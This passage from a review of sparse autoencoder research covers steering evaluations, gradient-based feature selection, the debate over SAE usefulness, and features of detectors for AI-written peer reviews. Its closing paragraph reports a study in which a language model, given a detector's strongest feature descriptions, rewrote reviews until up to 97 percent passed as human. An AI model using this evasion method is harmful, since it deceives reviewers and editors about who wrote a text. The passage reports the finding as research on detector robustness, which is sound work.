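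For interpretability, they used the description test from SAEBench. For steering, Wang, Hu and colleagues took 100 features from each SAE and added each one's direction to the model's internal state while the model answered general instructions:

x′ = x + αmv

Here x is the internal state, v is the feature's direction, m sets the scale (for example, the feature's highest activation), and α is the strength of the change. They chose the best of six strengths on five instructions and tested it on five others. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for containing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the steering score combined the ratings:

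score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A fluent answer that follows the instruction but only partly includes the concept gets 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. An answer without the concept gets 0, however well written it is.

The researchers compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Tau was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE steers better in about 65 percent of pairs, so picking the more interpretable of two SAEs is better than choosing at random but still often wrong.

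The relationship also depends on the kind of SAE:

| SAEs compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| About 50 active features per token | 0.54 |
| About 160 | 0.18 |
| About 520 | −0.22 |
| About 820 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, all SAEs | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B, all SAEs | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 2B, all SAEs | 0.22 |

Each sparsity level has only 15 SAEs, and only the result for 50 active features is significant at the 5 percent level. The negative values could easily be due to chance. Noise in both scores may also make the relationship look weaker than it is.

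Wang, Hu and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best by amplifying each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most probable next tokens changed. Keeping the features with the largest changes raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B and from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen, still low on a scale that goes up to 2. Tau between an SAE's interpretability and the improvement in its steering score was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

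They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features, but this goes further than the evidence. The last comparison uses the percentage improvement over each SAE's starting score. An SAE that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 improves by 200 percent, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.40 improves by 100 percent, even though the second steers better both before and after. The result shows that interpretability does not predict an SAE's percentage gain from selection, but leaves open whether the more interpretable SAEs still steer better afterwards. The study also compares averages for whole SAEs, and language models rather than people did all the judging.

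Dugan and colleagues found a closer link between two of the criteria when they compared individual features. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time, then compared the resulting change in the detector's output with the change from switching the feature off directly. If the description is right and the detector relies on the feature, the two changes should be similar. For one detector of AI-written peer reviews, the rank correlation between the changes was 0.78 among the features with the lowest description scores and 0.87 among those with the highest. All of these features had passed the 0.7 threshold, so the comparison doesn't cover badly described ones.

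### Features that correlate with an output without affecting it

Researchers often choose sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for steering because their activations correlate with the behaviour they want to change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that such correlations are generally not enough to predict what an edit will do. Suppose two features always have the same activation, and an answer becomes more probable whenever they are active. The model might use only the first feature or only the second. The recorded data would be the same either way, but removing the first feature would change the answer only if the model uses that feature.

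The missing information is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change with a small change in the internal state. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an edit as

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

where H is the internal state, Δ(H) is the edit, F(H) is the output of interest and ∇F(H) is its gradient. If an edit lowers a feature's activation by 2 and the output rises by 0.1 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is −0.2. The estimate is exact only for very small edits, because the gradient may change along the way.

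In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changes this probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but their overall figures show a similar pattern. For removals that had any effect, gradients predicted the direction correctly 91 to 97 percent of the time across four pairs of models and SAEs, compared with only 17 to 35 percent for a regression of the output on the feature's activation. The regression did worse than chance partly because it used only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the text.

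A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour should therefore use gradients or trial edits to select features. An editor faces a similar problem with readers, because a feature that predicts clicks may not cause them.

### Known tasks and unknown concepts

Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are worth using. The critics' main evidence comes from two large 2025 studies, which Peng and colleagues summarise. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE features on 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the language model's internal states, even when labelled examples were scarce or contained errors. Wu and colleagues created AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts. Four simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting the concepts, and both prompting and fine-tuning beat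 them at steering. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

Peng and colleagues accept these results but reply that all the tasks start from a concept the researcher already has. A person who wants texts about dogs can simply ask a language model to find them. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the concept is the answer being sought, as in "What makes people click on a headline?" Their two examples of success are HypotheSAEs and a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues of how a language model writes rhymes, which used a method closely related to SAEs. In that study, after the model had written a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the line that would end with that word. Further experiments confirmed that the model was planning ahead.

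There are good reasons to expect this difference. An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original internal state, which puts the SAE at a disadvantage in detecting a known concept. An unreliable feature does less harm in discovery, because the analyst can still test its description on new texts. Carlson relies on the same distinction when proposing that economists use SAEs.

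However, Peng and colleagues count a concept as "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand. Surprise is a familiar concept, for example, but a researcher may not have known that it predicts clicks. An SAE can therefore discover an "unknown" concept that an expert would find obvious.

Both positions can be tested further. Peng and colleagues' position would be weakened if a method without an SAE, given the same texts and budget, found as many varied features that held up on new data. HypotheSAEs outperformed HypoGeniC in such a comparison, but language models have improved greatly since early 2025, so the comparison should be repeated. Peng and colleagues also drew their distinction after seeing most of the results it explains, so new results would be a fairer test.

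If SAEs repeatedly beat equally well-informed alternatives on known tasks, that would count against the critics. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched SAE features to the tags that users had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". They also filtered out features with little effect on the output and chose a separate steering strength for each remaining feature. With these changes, SAEs came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still did worse than prompting. Their method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags in each run, so it shows how well SAEs can steer when they have a good feature for the concept, but not how often they have one.

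The SAE classifier's advantage over the fine-tuned AI-text detector probably comes from avoiding fine-tuning rather than from the SAE. On one set of unfamiliar texts, the detector had an F1 of 0.75, while a classifier using well-described SAE features reached 0.92. Those features came from SAEs applied to the internal states of the original Gemma model. With SAEs applied to the fine-tuned detector's states, the score was also 0.75. The right comparison would be a simple classifier on the original model's internal states, without an SAE.

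Lamsiyah and colleagues report a more recent result that supports the critics. In a 2026 benchmark, researchers steered a model to answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated directly from the model's internal states scored 84.5, while one calculated from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not have caused the whole difference.

### What an auditor, a social scientist and a developer need

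A feature that is useful for one purpose can be harmful for a different one. In another example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, a feature for the language of a text is useful for making a chatbot answer in Italian, but removing it improves the results of a search engine that should find relevant documents in any language.

People with different jobs can also judge the same feature differently. One feature in the detector of AI-written peer reviews is described as "double colons following bolded markdown section headers". It is active on 54,293 reviews written by GPT-4o and only 11 written by people.

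An auditor judging whether the detector's verdicts are justified needs to know that the detector relies on the feature and that other people can apply the feature's description. This feature does well on both criteria. Wang and colleagues would add that the auditor should be able to apply the rule without access to the model or its code. That is also possible here, since a reviewer accused of using AI could look for the colons in her own text. The auditor doesn't need the feature to be new, and may well prefer an obvious one.

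A social scientist who wants to know how AI is changing peer review would learn little from a formatting habit. She would probably learn more from another of the detector's features, the use of "seem" or "seems" to express an opinion. This feature is active on 59,993 human reviews and only 1,133 written by Llama, which suggests that people hedge their judgments more. She mainly needs a feature to add something to the target variable and tell experts something they did not know. She does not need evidence that the detector relies on the feature, as long as its description predicts authorship on new reviews.

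A developer needs to know whether a feature will keep working. A version of the detector trained on GPT-4o's reviews had an F1 of 0.999 on new reviews by GPT-4o but only 0.89 on reviews by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of what it learned was specific to GPT-4o. Kantamneni and colleagues recommended removing all features based on formatting. Dugan and colleagues disagree, arguing that a habit AI systems show consistently across contexts is legitimate evidence. The developer can settle this for each feature by testing it on texts from other models. She may also keep a poorly described feature if removing it makes the detector worse, though an auditor would have reason to object.

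Features that people can act on also help those who want to evade the detector. Dugan and colleagues gave a language model a list of the strongest features in each AI-written review, with their descriptions and the passages that activated them, and asked it to rewrite the review. After up to three rounds, 97 percent of the reviews that one detector had caught now passed as human. Simply asking the model to make the text sound more human worked at most 8.7 percent of the time on any detector tested. Another detector was harder to evade, with 22 percent of reviews passing after three rounds, apparently because its evidence was spread over about 150 features. Relying on so many features also makes its decisions harder for an auditor to understand.
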